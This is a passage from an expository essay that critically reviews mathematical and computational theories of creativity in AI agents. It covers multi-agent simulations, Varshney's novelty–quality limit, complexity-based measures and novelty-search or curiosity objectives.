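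We could easily repair this by adding either a random number or the agent's memory to the inputs, but the two repairs describe different agents. Suppose an agent's constraints allow 1,000 melodies. After 1,000 attempts, an agent that picks one at random each time will have written only about 632 different melodies, while an agent that uses its memory to avoid repeats will have written all 1,000.

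Their account of taste also needs repair. They collect all of an agent's verdicts into an "evaluation space", but this set doesn't record which verdict belongs to which artefact. If one agent loves melody A and hates melody B, and another has the opposite taste, both have the same evaluation space. It would be better to store each artefact with its verdict.

### Four extreme agents

Velardo and Vallati describe four limiting cases to show that the framework can predict behaviour. Some of the predictions hold when randomness is added to generation.

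By definition, a finite generator, such as the template poetry program, eventually runs out of new artefacts if every artefact has some chance of appearing and the update operator never enlarges the set. However, any program whose output has a maximum size is a finite generator, and the set can be very large. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. For most programs, it is therefore more useful to ask how many artefacts are likely to appear in the time available.

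The random walk agent updates itself at random, without looking at any artefacts. Velardo and Vallati conclude that it cannot learn, which also follows, because its changes do not depend on which artefacts were good. Strictly speaking, though, their definition excludes this agent, because their update operator requires an artefact as input.

They treat the always satisfied and always unsatisfied systems as one case, arguing that both effectively have no evaluation and so output artefacts at random. This is right for the satisfied system. But they also say that evaluation decides whether an artefact becomes output, so an agent that rejects everything would output nothing, which is close to Wiggins's hopeless uninspiration.

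The misunderstood genius has no external constraints. It can make anything its internal constraints allow, and its peers fail to recognise its work. The lack of external constraints explains the agent's range, again given randomness, but not its neglect, which depends on what its peers like and how much of the work they see. Such an agent can also make conventional work. If its peers would accept 1% of its possible artefacts and it chose at random from all of them, there would be a 63% chance that they liked at least one of its first 100. The term "misunderstood genius" is mostly a label for a familiar idea about artists. Velardo and Vallati cite van Gogh and late Beethoven as milder examples, but they describe these artists as having unusual constraints rather than none.

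### Machines as the audience

Velardo and Vallati also classify creativity by who generates and who evaluates:

- humans for humans
- humans with computer assistance, for humans
- AI for humans, the main subject of computational creativity
- AI for AI

They call the first three "anthropocentric" because a human evaluates the result. The list leaves out humans who create for machines, such as people who write headlines to suit a search engine's ranking algorithm. They are most interested in AI for AI, which they hope will help us understand human creativity by comparison and reveal the limits of what humans can evaluate.

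In 2001, Rob Saunders and John Gero simulated AI systems creating work for other AI systems, so the 2016 claim that nobody had studied this was wrong. Their agents made pictures, judged how novel they were and shared the interesting ones. *A Training-Free Novelty Detection Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Social Creativity Simulations* (Motz, Verhoef and Saunders, 2026) reports that these agents formed cliques and that their styles diverged. Later researchers varied the social rules. For instance, Linkola, Takala and Toivonen, in *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents veto artefacts and vote on which ones entered the domain.

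Simulations of creative agents had rarely included more than about 20 agents, because each agent needed its own trained model to detect novelty. Motz and colleagues avoided this by having all the agents share one image-recognition network. Each agent remembers the features of up to 1,000 pictures and compares a new picture with the 15 most similar ones. This let them run simulations of 50, 100 and 250 agents for 2,500 steps each, with five runs for every combination of settings.

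Every agent has a preferred level of novelty, p, between 0 and 1. Its interest is highest near p and falls off when a picture is too familiar or too strange. At each step, the agent breeds a new picture from earlier ones. If the agent finds the new picture interesting enough, it sends the picture to 1, 5 or 25 other agents chosen at random. A recipient that also finds the picture interesting enough accepts it into the shared domain.

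The agents that preferred familiar pictures sent several times as many pictures as those that preferred strange ones. Recipients accepted a smaller share of their pictures, but these agents still dominated the domain because they sent so many. In an invented example, an agent that sends 4,000 pictures and has 10% accepted contributes 400, while one that sends 500 and has 35% accepted contributes 175.

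The cause is a mismatch between the agents' tastes and the way they make pictures. The agents preferred an average novelty of 0.5, but their pictures averaged only 0.3 to 0.35. Under Motz and colleagues' formula, a picture with a novelty of 0.33 scores 0.80 for an agent that prefers 0.33, but only about 0.21 for one that prefers 0.65. The agent that prefers more novelty therefore seldom approves of its own work. A different method of making pictures could change which agents dominate, so the result doesn't show that conventional artists generally dominate.

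### Whether a few agents dominate

Velardo and Vallati expect creative societies to form scale-free networks, in which most members have few connections and a few hubs have a great many. The share of members with k connections is roughly proportional to k^−γ, where γ is usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, members with 100 connections are about 316 times rarer than members with 10. Velardo and Vallati say the hubs would drive everyone else's style, and agents who opposed the prevailing style would usually end up on the margins.

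None of this follows from the seven parts, which don't specify who sees whose work. For example, if ten agents each showed everything to the other nine, they would all fit the definition, but each would have nine connections and there would be no hubs. Velardo and Vallati take the claim from research on other networks, such as the World Wide Web, where new links tend to go to members that already have many. To derive it, they would have to add a rule for how agents choose whose work to look at. The simulation by Motz and colleagues chose recipients at random, so popularity could not attract more attention, yet some agents still contributed far more than others.

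Since 2026, researchers have been able to compare the claim with Moltbook, a large social network where language-model agents post, comment and vote. Its members write texts for one another, though it isn't an art world. Attention there is very unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement.

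It is less clear whether the network is strictly scale-free. The exponents in *MoltGraph* range from 1.95 to 2.83, close to the usual values, but a power law fitted the data so poorly that the paper cautions against claiming one. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds a power law, but in the number of posts per community rather than in the connections between agents.

The claim that hubs drive style has less support. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tracked the meaning and vocabulary of Moltbook posts over time. The average topic soon stabilised, but individual posts stayed diverse. Agents largely ignored feedback and didn't adapt to those they interacted with, and no agent kept its influence for long. Li and colleagues suggest that what an agent writes depends mainly on its underlying model or initial prompt.

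The seven parts can explain this. A hub can change other agents' styles only if their update operators respond to its work, and Velardo and Vallati treat the update operator as optional. A society could therefore have very popular members with almost no influence, as Moltbook seems to.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared social memory. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world that has one. Its language-model agents have limited lifespans, but their texts remain after they die, and later agents can read and modify them. A separate language model, which doesn't intervene, analysed the results and found branching families of texts that built on earlier ones, a division of labour and attempts at government. Moltbook and TerraLingua differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the lasting texts caused the different outcomes.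 It still suggests that a model of a creative society needs a store of work outside any one agent's memory, which the seven-part definition lacks.

### From individual tastes to a society's taste

A model of a society also needs a way to derive what the society accepts from what its members like. Velardo and Vallati describe only the spread of opinion, as probability distributions over the verdicts that similar agents would give. In *Extending the Creative Systems Framework for the Analysis of Creative Agent Societies*, Linkola and Kantosalo (2019) give every agent its own N, V and Q, and add an aggregation function, Π. This function takes all the agents at a given time and returns three sets of artefacts: those the society accepts, those it can reach and those it values. Π could represent a vote, an average of scores or the decision of a few experts.

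They can then define conditions of a whole society, much as Wiggins defined uninspiration for one agent. In a "conceptual mismatch", the society can't agree to accept anything, and in an "artistic disagreement" it can't agree to value anything. A society is "harmonious" if it values exactly what it accepts and "charged" if the two sets differ substantially. Harmony can lead to stagnation, because the society has no reason to change one set to fit the other.

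They also define a gatekeeper as an agent whose removal would substantially change what the society values. Suppose there are three melodies and three agents. Agent 1 values A and B, agent 2 values B and C, and agent 3 values A and C. If we count any change as substantial, whether agent 1 is a gatekeeper depends on how the society decides:

| Support a melody needs | Valued by the society | Valued without agent 1 | Is agent 1 a gatekeeper? |
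|---|---|---|---|
| All the agents | nothing | C | yes |
| More than half | A, B, C | C | yes |
| At least one agent | A, B, C | A, B, C | no |

By symmetry, the same answers hold for agents 2 and 3, so under majority rule all three are gatekeepers even though they have equal power. Linkola and Kantosalo suggest that decision-making may be fairly balanced in a society without gatekeepers. This example shows that it can also be balanced when every agent is a gatekeeper.

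The extension leaves Π and "substantial change" for the analyst to define, so it can't be used to make predictions until both are defined. But it offers a good way to test claims about influence. A researcher runs a simulation twice with the same random numbers, altering or removing one agent partway through the second run. If a change of style happens only in the first run, that agent probably caused it. The researcher then repeats the comparison with other random numbers to check that the result wasn't due to chance.

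Removing the most popular agent from a simulation like the one by Motz and colleagues could test the claim about hubs. The test would also need runs that remove a less popular agent, since removing any agent might disturb the society somewhat. It wouldn't work on Moltbook, because nobody can rerun Moltbook.

### Standards of one's own

The agents in these simulations judge pictures without human help, but a programmer chose how they judge. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, asks when a program's standards become its own, and sets three conditions for "creative autonomy":

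- The system can evaluate a creation without asking anyone.
- It can change its standards without someone telling it when or how.
- Neither its evaluations nor its changes are purely random.

The picture-making agents meet the first condition but not the second. Their memories grow, so a picture can become boring, but each agent's preferred level of novelty stays fixed.

Jennings argues that a system needs more contact with others to become autonomous. In the model, a creator starts with no standards of its own. It learns to predict what each critic would think and combines these predictions into an opinion, giving more weight to critics it likes. At first, its opinions only reflect those of its critics. Jennings borrows three processes from human psychology that could give the creator independent standards. It might protect its pride in past work, come to believe inaccurate explanations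 it has given for its own tastes, or try to stay fairly close to several admired critics at once.

Pride could work as follows if the creator takes a weighted average of its critics' opinions. Suppose critic A would score a poem 0.9 and critic B 0.4. If the creator gives A a weight of 0.8 and B 0.2, its own score is 0.80, and it stores the poem as a success. Later it loses respect for A and changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, so the poem's score falls to 0.55. If the creator can't tolerate a score below 0.70, it has to make up the missing 0.15 by adding a standard of its own, perhaps a liking for the poem's short lines. It will then apply this standard to other poems, whatever A and B think of them.

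Rewriting V in this way could let the creator overrate its own work, but its wish to stay close to critics it admires limits that risk somewhat.

Jennings thinks a system with only one critic would fail the test of autonomy, because the critic could keep prodding it until it adopted the standards the critic wanted. With many critics, the effects would be too tangled for any one critic to control. This is a good argument that the system would be hard to manipulate, but that isn't enough for autonomy, since the weather is also hard to control and isn't autonomous. Jennings acknowledges that the idea needs empirical work, and offers no simulation of it.

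### A language model as artist and another as mentor

In *Creative Agents*, Imasato, Miyazawa and colleagues (2025) tested how feedback affects a language-model artist. Each of their 24 simulations had two artists and a mentor, all played by Google's Gemini. The artists wrote descriptions of paintings, and an image generator turned them into pictures. The mentor judged the pictures, but only one artist received its criticism. Both artists reflected on their work after every step and revised the text describing themselves.

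To make value measurable, Imasato and colleagues told the agents that artworks using blue were highly creative. In half of the simulations, the favoured colour changed to red at step 4. The mentor also liked green in half of the simulations. They measured novelty by comparing each picture and its description with earlier and later works, including 50 famous paintings.

The artist with a mentor scored higher for novelty overall (p = 0.01). It also mentioned red or green in about half of its descriptions when those colours were valued, while the isolated artist hardly mentioned them. Feedback made little difference for blue, because both artists used it from the start.

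The result for green follows almost directly from the setup, since that preference appeared only in the mentor's own description and only one artist heard from the mentor. The result for red is more interesting because both artists had access to the new rule, but the isolated one mostly failed to act on it. Criticism therefore seems to have helped the other artist use information it already had.

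The evidence on novelty is weaker. The mentored artist scored significantly higher at steps 5 and 6, just after the change of colour, but the isolated artist scored significantly higher at step 8. With ten steps to compare, some differences are likely to appear by chance, and only the one at step 5 (p = 0.0007) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Imasato and colleagues say the mentored artist scored higher at steps 5 and 6 because it was catching up with the new trend. If so, those scores reflect how quickly it followed instructions.

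This is AI for AI by Velardo and Vallati's definition, and therefore non-anthropocentric, because a machine evaluated the work. But people wrote the rule about colours, and the mentor had learned to discuss art from human writing. The classification depends on who evaluates the work, but whose standards the evaluator applies matters at least as much. The artist also lacks creative autonomy in Jennings's sense, because the program determined when it reflected and it had only one critic. In one simulation, the mentor kept suggesting green until the artist left out blue altogether, then criticised the artist for leaving it out.

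## Proving general results about creative systems

Each derivation so far concerned one agent, such as the program that varies a template or the agent that edits three-letter strings. A general theorem would cover every agent of a given kind, including ones nobody has built. The information theorist Lav Varshney set out to prove such theorems. The University of Illinois project description, *A Mathematical Theory of Creativity*, compares this aim to thermodynamics, which established limits for all energy systems. According to the description, the first step is to set up a "closed deductive system" that keeps only the most important aspects of the problem.

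### Making the terms measurable

The Creative Systems Framework (CSF) is too permissive for proving general results, because it accepts any value rule and originally had no measure of novelty. A theorem relating novelty to value requires a numerical measure of each, and assumptions about which artefacts in the domain score well on both.

The domain usually supplies the function that measures value, but novelty can be measured in many ways. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the distance between a response and a reference set of other responses. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* uses the share of short word sequences in a model's output that never occurred in its training data. These measures can give different results, since a story told in familiar phrases may still have a plot unlike any other. A theorem about one measure therefore needn't hold for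 another.

*Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) starts from general requirements instead. It proposes eight postulates for a creativity formula, including that the score depends continuously on novelty, value and surprise, and that an object is creative only if it has all three. Many formulas satisfy these two postulates, such as multiplying the three scores or taking the lowest, and they can rank objects differently. An object that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 beats one that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 if we multiply (0.162 against 0.075), but loses if we take the lowest score (0.2 against 0.3).

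### Varshney's limit on novelty and quality

In *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), Varshney studies combinational creativity, such as inventing recipes from known ingredients. Quality is a function suited to the domain. Novelty is Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a new artefact changes the overall picture of past work. To calculate it, we take the inspiration set, meaning the existing artefacts in the domain, and work out how common each type is. We then add the new artefact, work out the shares again, and compare the two distributions using relative entropy:

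D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / r(x))

Here p(x) and r(x) are the shares of type x after and before the addition. The result is zero if nothing has changed.

Suppose a domain contains 100 works, of which 80 are type A, 15 type B and 5 type C. Adding another A produces a Bayesian surprise of about 0.00002 bits, while adding another C produces about 0.0013 bits, roughly 70 times as much. If the domain contained 1,000 works in the same proportions, another C would produce only about a ninetieth as much surprise, because a new work changes the estimated distribution of types less when the domain already contains many works.

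Varshney finds that the highest novelty an agent can achieve at a given quality follows a curve like the capacity–cost curve in information theory. That curve gives the most information a sender can transmit through a noisy channel at a given average cost, such as transmitter power. The sender chooses how often to use each signal, much as a creative agent chooses how often to make each type of artefact. Accepting lower quality is like using more power. The domain's maturity determines which curve applies. Varshney and Varshney (2023) restate the result in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*: on average, higher quality implies lower novelty, and a young domain allows more of both.

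The limit applies to averages, so a single work can still be both the most novel and the best. Varshney also extends the result to diverse audiences and to cases where the agent must estimate quality from samples. Estimation is hardest for the types that contribute most to novelty. If ratings vary equally within each type, an estimate of quality based on the five Cs has four times the standard error of one based on the 80 As.

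Bayesian surprise is awkward to apply to entirely new types. Relative entropy depends on the order in which we compare the distributions, though the order makes little difference for types A, B and C. But a type that has never occurred before is infinitely novel in the order used above and scores only 0.014 bits in the reverse order, about 12 times the score of another C. The measure is therefore better suited to scoring recombinations of known elements than inventions on the scale of Kekulé's ring.

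### A simplified case

Surprisal, a simpler measure of novelty, shows where the trade-off comes from. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (Hazard, Resnick and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the negative logarithm of an event's probability. If we use base 2 and treat past frequency as the probability, halving a type's frequency adds one bit of surprisal.

| Type | Share of past work | Surprisal | Quality |
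|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| B | 15% | 2.74 | 0.6 |
| C | 5% | 4.32 | 0.2 |

The agent chooses what share of its output to give each type. It maximizes average surprisal while keeping average quality at or above a minimum.

| Minimum average quality | Best output | Highest average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All C | 4.32 |
| 0.4 | Half B, half C | 3.53 |
| 0.6 | All B | 2.74 |
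| 0.75 | Half A, half B | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | All A | 0.32 |

The best mix isn't always obvious. An agent could also reach an average quality of 0.75 by combining A with a little C, but its average surprisal would be only 1.18.

Raising the minimum average quality can never raise the highest surprisal an agent can achieve. Every mix with an average quality of at least 0.75 also has an average of at least 0.6, so an agent with the lower minimum can choose any mix available to an agent with the higher one. This argument works for any measures of novelty and quality. It also works for tightening a constraint in any maximization problem, so the result is not specific to creativity.

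Novelty and quality conflict only if rare types are worse in the domain. If type C had a quality of 0.95, the agent could make only C, and any minimum quality up to 0.95 would not reduce its novelty. Rare types may well be worse in a mature domain, where people have had time to repeat what works and abandon what doesn't. But a type can also be rare because few people have thought of it. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested a related assumption about the wording of texts. In human writing, the rarity of an expression's word sequences had no detectable effect (p = 0.92) on whether readers judged it pragmatic, which roughly means that it made sense in context.

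The conflict can also disappear as the agent works. Suppose there are 100 past works and the agent, aiming for a quality of 0.6, adds 100 Bs. Type B now makes up 57.5% of all work, so its surprisal falls to 0.80, while type A's share falls to 40% and its surprisal rises to 1.32. Type A is now both better and more novel than type B, so the table above describes the agent's best choice only at the start.

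### Constraints on agents that fall short of the limit

Varshney and Varshney apply the limit to safety. They argue that safety rules make creativity harder because restricting what a generative model may produce narrows the range of novelty and quality it can achieve. They also note that people are often more creative under constraints, but distinguish this from the statistical limit, which describes optimal systems.

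Suppose an agent imitates the past, so that 80% of its outputs are type A, 15% are type B and 5% are type C. Its average surprisal is 0.88. If we forbid type A and the agent keeps B and C in their old proportions, its average surprisal rises to 3.13, but its average quality falls from 0.82 to 0.50. The rule made the agent more novel because its average surprisal had been far below the maximum of 4.32.

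The argument about safety holds for an optimal system, though even that system loses nothing from a rule that only forbids artefacts it had no reason to make. For an actual model, we would have to measure the effect of each rule. A ban on clichés, for example, would probably affect a model's poetry quite differently from a ban on dangerous instructions.

### What a correlation can show about a theorem

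In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to make six small language models more original. They amplified the weights important for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise". The models then suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, and people rated the suggestions for originality, surprise and utility.

In the unmodified models' suggestions, utility was negatively correlated with both originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64). The modified models' suggestions were more original and surprising, but less useful. Schapiro, Park and colleagues call the loss of utility an expected result of the trade-off that Varshney established.

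The correlation of −0.49 is good evidence that more original suggestions tended to be less useful in this task, though originality accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in utility. It therefore supports the assumption that creates a conflict. But the correlation only describes what some agents did, so it can't confirm or refute the theorem, which follows from its premises and concerns the best any agent could do.

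Novelty and quality can be positively correlated across a model's answers even when there is a trade-off between them among the best answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers. Eight score 0.1 for both novelty and quality, one scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.5 for quality, and one scores 0.5 for novelty and 0.9 for quality. The correlation is 0.76 because most of the answers are bad in both respects, but choosing between the two best answers still means giving up some novelty or some quality.

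The theorem doesn't imply that the modified models had to become less useful, because a model has to give up utility for originality only if it is already at the limit, and these models were probably well short of it. When Schapiro, Park and colleagues asked the unmodified models for lists of unrelated nouns, about a quarter of each model's words came from the ten it used most often.

They also measured how much of the space of possible ratings each version covered, counting a point as covered if at least one suggestion matched or beat it on all three ratings. The modified models covered 15.2% more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), so we can't tell whether the method made better combinations of originality and utility possible or just traded one for the other.

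Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Combinatorial Creativity*. They trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters on an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links. Each model had to find a path between two concepts while using certain labels and avoiding others. Paths counted as more novel if they were longer or used rarer labels, and as more useful if they met more of these requirements. At all three sizes, novelty tended to fall as the number of requirements rose. The researchers suggest this trade-off between novelty and usefulness is a fundamental feature of today's language models.

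The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. For any pair of concepts, extra requirements can only reduce the number of valid paths, so the most novel valid path can't become more novel. But the models may have lost novelty only because the task got harder. Models of the two smaller sizes mostly failed by inventing concepts or links. A more informative test would compare each model's path with the most novel valid path up to some maximum length, which an exhaustive search could find in a small enough network. If the gap widened as requirements were added, the cause would be the model rather than the limit on novelty. Models of up to 100 million parameters are also a weak basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger.

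### Results that come mostly from the definition

PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* reports a different limit, which the creativity researcher David Cropley derived for language models. Cropley defines creativity as the product of novelty and effectiveness, and treats a probable next word as effective but not novel and an improbable one as novel but ineffective. If novelty equals one minus effectiveness, creativity can't exceed 0.25, its value when both are 0.5.

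The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the premise that unlikely words are ineffective. The last word of a good joke is often both unlikely and highly effective. If effectiveness could vary independently of probability, the product could reach 1.

Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) use a definition with nearly the opposite effect. They define a creative outcome as utility multiplied by learning, where learning depends mostly on how much an idea's success or failure changes people's beliefs about its utility. An idea scores highest when everyone expected it to be useless but it works, which they call "implausible utility". A strange idea that fails as expected scores zero. An agent maximizing its score therefore has no reason to give up utility for strangeness, so the conflict between novelty and quality largely goes away.

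*Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) defines creativity as novelty multiplied by quality. It shows that, under this definition, a model's overall score equals its quality added up over increasingly novel parts of a benchmark. The same improvement in quality therefore raises the score nine times as much on a task with a novelty of 0.9 as on one with a novelty of 0.1. This gives researchers a reason to test models on unusual tasks, although it doesn't predict how any model will do on them.

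### Why changes to axioms matter most

*Transformational Creativity in Science* presents a theorem about changing a conceptual space. Schapiro, Black and Varshney represent a scientific theory as a directed acyclic graph, which consists of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a constraint on what scientists accept, and an arrow from one constraint to another means the first depends on the second. Constraints that depend on no others are axioms, and the rest are rules. A constraint's transformative potential is the number of constraints that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

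Suppose a theory has axioms X and Y. Rule 1 depends on X, rules 2, 3 and 4 depend on rule 1, and rule 5 depends on Y. Then X has a transformative potential of 4, rule 1 has 3, and Y has 1.

The theorem states that the constraint with the most potential must be an axiom. The proof starts with the rule that has the most dependents. Like every rule, it depends on another constraint. That constraint's dependents include the rule and everything that depends on the rule, so it has at least one more dependent than the rule does. It can't be a rule itself, because no rule has more dependents than the first one. It must therefore be an axiom, and it has more dependents than any rule.

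The theorem guarantees only that some axiom ranks first in potential. In the example, changing rule 1 has more potential than changing Y, even though Y is an axiom.

The result follows mostly from the definitions. A constraint's potential is the number of constraints that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and the chains of dependence end at axioms, so the constraint with the highest potential must be an axiom. Someone who doubted that axioms matter most would object that this count gives every dependent equal weight, so an axiom that supports four trivial formulas ranks above one that supports three central laws.

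The definition of an arrow is a more serious problem. Schapiro, Black and Varshney draw an arrow from one constraint to another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Every number divisible by 4 is even, so the arrow goes from "divisible by 4" to "even", and "even" is the axiom. But we normally deduce that a number is even because it is divisible by 4, so the definition treats the conclusion as the axiom. One of their own examples is the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which Euclid deduced from the parallel postulate.

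An analyst could also add a constraint that everything satisfies, such as "is a possible artefact". Every other constraint would then have an arrow to it, so it would become the only axiom and have the greatest potential. The simplest fix is to let the analyst decide which constraints depend on which. The proof still works, but the results rely on the analyst's judgement.

Schapiro, Black and Varshney illustrate the theory with relativity, the Sun-centred solar system and non-Euclidean geometry. The graphs can describe these famous revolutions, but all three were chosen because someone changed an axiom. A proper test would be to draw the graph of a theory as scientists understood it before a discovery, then check whether the counts predicted how much the discovery changed. Schapiro, Black and Varshney propose studying a large collection of discoveries, and think the theory may suit formal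 fields such as mathematics best.

### Producing something new from examples

Some recent theorems depend less on the choice of definitions. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) builds on results that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved in 2025. In their setting, a source reveals, one at a time, the members of an unknown infinite set, such as all the grammatical sentences of a language. A generator tries to produce members that the source hasn't yet revealed. The setting comes from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, which Espírito Santo and colleagues had used to define novelty and transformational creativity.

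Kleinberg and Wei proved that a generator can eventually produce half of the set, under a precise definition of "half" for infinite sets, and that no generator can guarantee more. If the generator could repeat what it had seen, it could produce the whole set by copying. The limit of a half is intuitive because the source and the generator take turns, so the source may get to half of the members first. It is more surprising that a generator can reach a half without being told what the set is.

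This theorem describes what a generator gives up to be novel, but its notion of value is limited. Every member of the set counts equally, so a dull grammatical sentence has the same value as a brilliant one. Novelty is also binary, although *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* adds a parameter that adjusts how strictly the generator must avoid copying.

### Algorithmic information

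Algorithmic information theory measures individual objects, so it can do without the list of types and their frequencies that Bayesian surprise and surprisal both need. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Most strings have no such short program, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

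We can measure an artefact's novelty in the same way, as the length of the shortest program that produces it given the past works as input. A copy of a past work scores close to zero. Given the template poetry program's template and vocabulary, 17 bits plus a short fixed program are enough to specify any of its 99,980 poems. By this measure, none of the poems is very novel compared with the template, however strange the replacement word.

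Random noise has the highest complexity, so complexity can't measure creativity without some account of value. One candidate is logical depth, the physicist Charles Bennett's measure of how long a nearly shortest program for producing an object takes to run. Noise has little depth because a program can print it directly, while the digits of a number that is hard to calculate may have a lot. But depth measures the computation needed to produce an object, and many long calculations have results that nobody wants. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory, which *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) summarises, instead concerns how much an object improves an observer's ability to predict or compress what it sees.

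*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) argues that Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong tool because it describes the object without the constraints that the writer was trying to meet. It proposes measuring creative quality by the mutual information between the writer's choices, X, and the constraints, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the overall uncertainty about the choices, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the constraints. Suppose a writer uses eight words equally often, so H(X) is 3 bits. If the context always determines which word is right, the writer scores 3 bits. The score is zero for a writer who picks words at random, because the context makes no difference, and for one who always uses the same word, because there was never any uncertainty.

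Using mutual information avoids rewarding noise and removes the conflict between surprise and fit. But a program that answered each of eight prompts with a different arbitrary word would also score the full 3 bits, because mutual information measures only whether choices depend on constraints. Someone still has to judge whether they do so in a good way. *Calibrated Surprise* includes calculations for 20 pairs of texts, which is too few to show how often this matters.

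Kolmogorov complexity also has practical problems. No program can calculate it for every object, so researchers have to approximate it, for example by the size of a compressed file. The choice of programming language can also change an object's complexity by a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a novel but can exceed the information content of a haiku.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a further limit, which is that any consistent system of axioms and proof rules has a threshold that it can't prove any particular string's complexity exceeds. The same argument applies when the program has past works as input. An agent could therefore find a shorter program that produces its work and learn that the work is less novel than it seemed, but above the threshold it could never prove that no shorter program exists.

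## Turning creativity into an objective a machine can optimise

Varshney's limit describes the most novelty an agent can achieve at a given quality, but it doesn't help an agent reach that limit. To train an agent or guide its search, a builder has to write an objective, a number that the agent tries to maximise. In the Creative Systems Framework (CSF), the analyst has to supply this number as V, and in a Markov decision process it is already given in the reward.

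### Why "be creative" is hard to write as a reward

Novelty is awkward to train for because an artefact stops being novel once the agent has made it. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so a model rewarded for a new idea learns to repeat it. *Creative Priming* calls this the "creative paradox". A developer could compare each output with everything the agent has made before, but then the same poem would earn a different reward each time.

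The builder could instead compare outputs with a fixed reference. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards a model for correct but unusual reasoning, where "unusual" means unlikely under a frozen copy of the model. A reference that changed along with the model would weaken the signal as training went on. But with a frozen reference, an agent could produce the same ten poems every day and receive the full novelty reward each time.

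Value depends on the domain as well as the audience. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Creativity in AI* that value might mean beauty in visual art and logical correctness in science. Sometimes an audience values the novelty itself, admiring an artist for doing what nobody had done before.

Scoring artefacts one at a time also discourages variety. Suppose a model can tell one joke that scores 0.9 and fifty others that score 0.8. It maximises its average score by telling the best joke every time. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) avoids this by defining the objectives over all the model's possible responses. Quality is the expected usefulness of a response, diversity is the expected difference between two independent responses, and novelty is the expected distance from a response to the closest item in a reference set. Choosing equally among the other fifty jokes lowers quality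 by 0.1 compared with always telling the best one, but it raises diversity from zero, because two jokes chosen this way will differ 98% of the time.

An optimiser finds whatever scores highest, even if nobody wants it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Searching for novelty alone

In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later co-wrote *Creative Priming*, proposed dropping the goal altogether. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of candidates and favours those whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already seen. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and an archive of past candidates:

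ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, μᵢ)

If earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 5 metres along a corridor and k is 2, a robot that stops at 4 metres scores 1 and one that stops at 9 metres scores 5.

Novelty search works well when the obvious objective is misleading. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where heading straight for the exit led to a dead end. When they rewarded closeness to the exit, the search usually got stuck in the dead end, because a robot had to move away from the exit to make progress. Novelty search usually solved the maze, since stopping in the dead end was soon no longer novel.

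Novelty search does worse when it is easy to be different. A robot has to steer around walls to reach a new part of a maze, so novelty takes some skill. Producing new text takes no such skill, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10^74 sequences of 20 words, and a search could fill its archive with nonsense indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley later brought back a simple kind of value rule by adding a minimal criterion, a basic test that candidates must pass to reproduce, however novel they are.

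The results also depend on the choice of distance measure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, make a similar point about rewarding an agent for finding rarely seen things. If there are more possible objects than the agent could ever meet, what counts as rare depends entirely on how the agent groups them. For example, a search for new poems that compared only rhyme schemes would find many rhyme schemes but might never find a new subject.

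### Curiosity and its attraction to noise

A curiosity reward replaces the fixed distance with the size of the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. This draws the agent towards whatever it doesn't yet understand, but some things stay unpredictable however long it studies them. An agent that finds a television showing random static can keep earning a high reward by watching it, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

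Rewarding prediction error fails because the error includes both uncertainty that learning can reduce and randomness that it can't. One remedy is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. When the agent watches static, the models should eventually all predict the same average, so the reward fades. Another remedy is to reward information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

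### Compression progress

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, proposes rewarding the improvement in a model rather than its error. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. When it finds one, its reward is the number of bits it has saved:

reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

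Both models encode the same history, so the reward measures what the agent has learned. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes little space to write down and greatly shortens the record of every falling apple.

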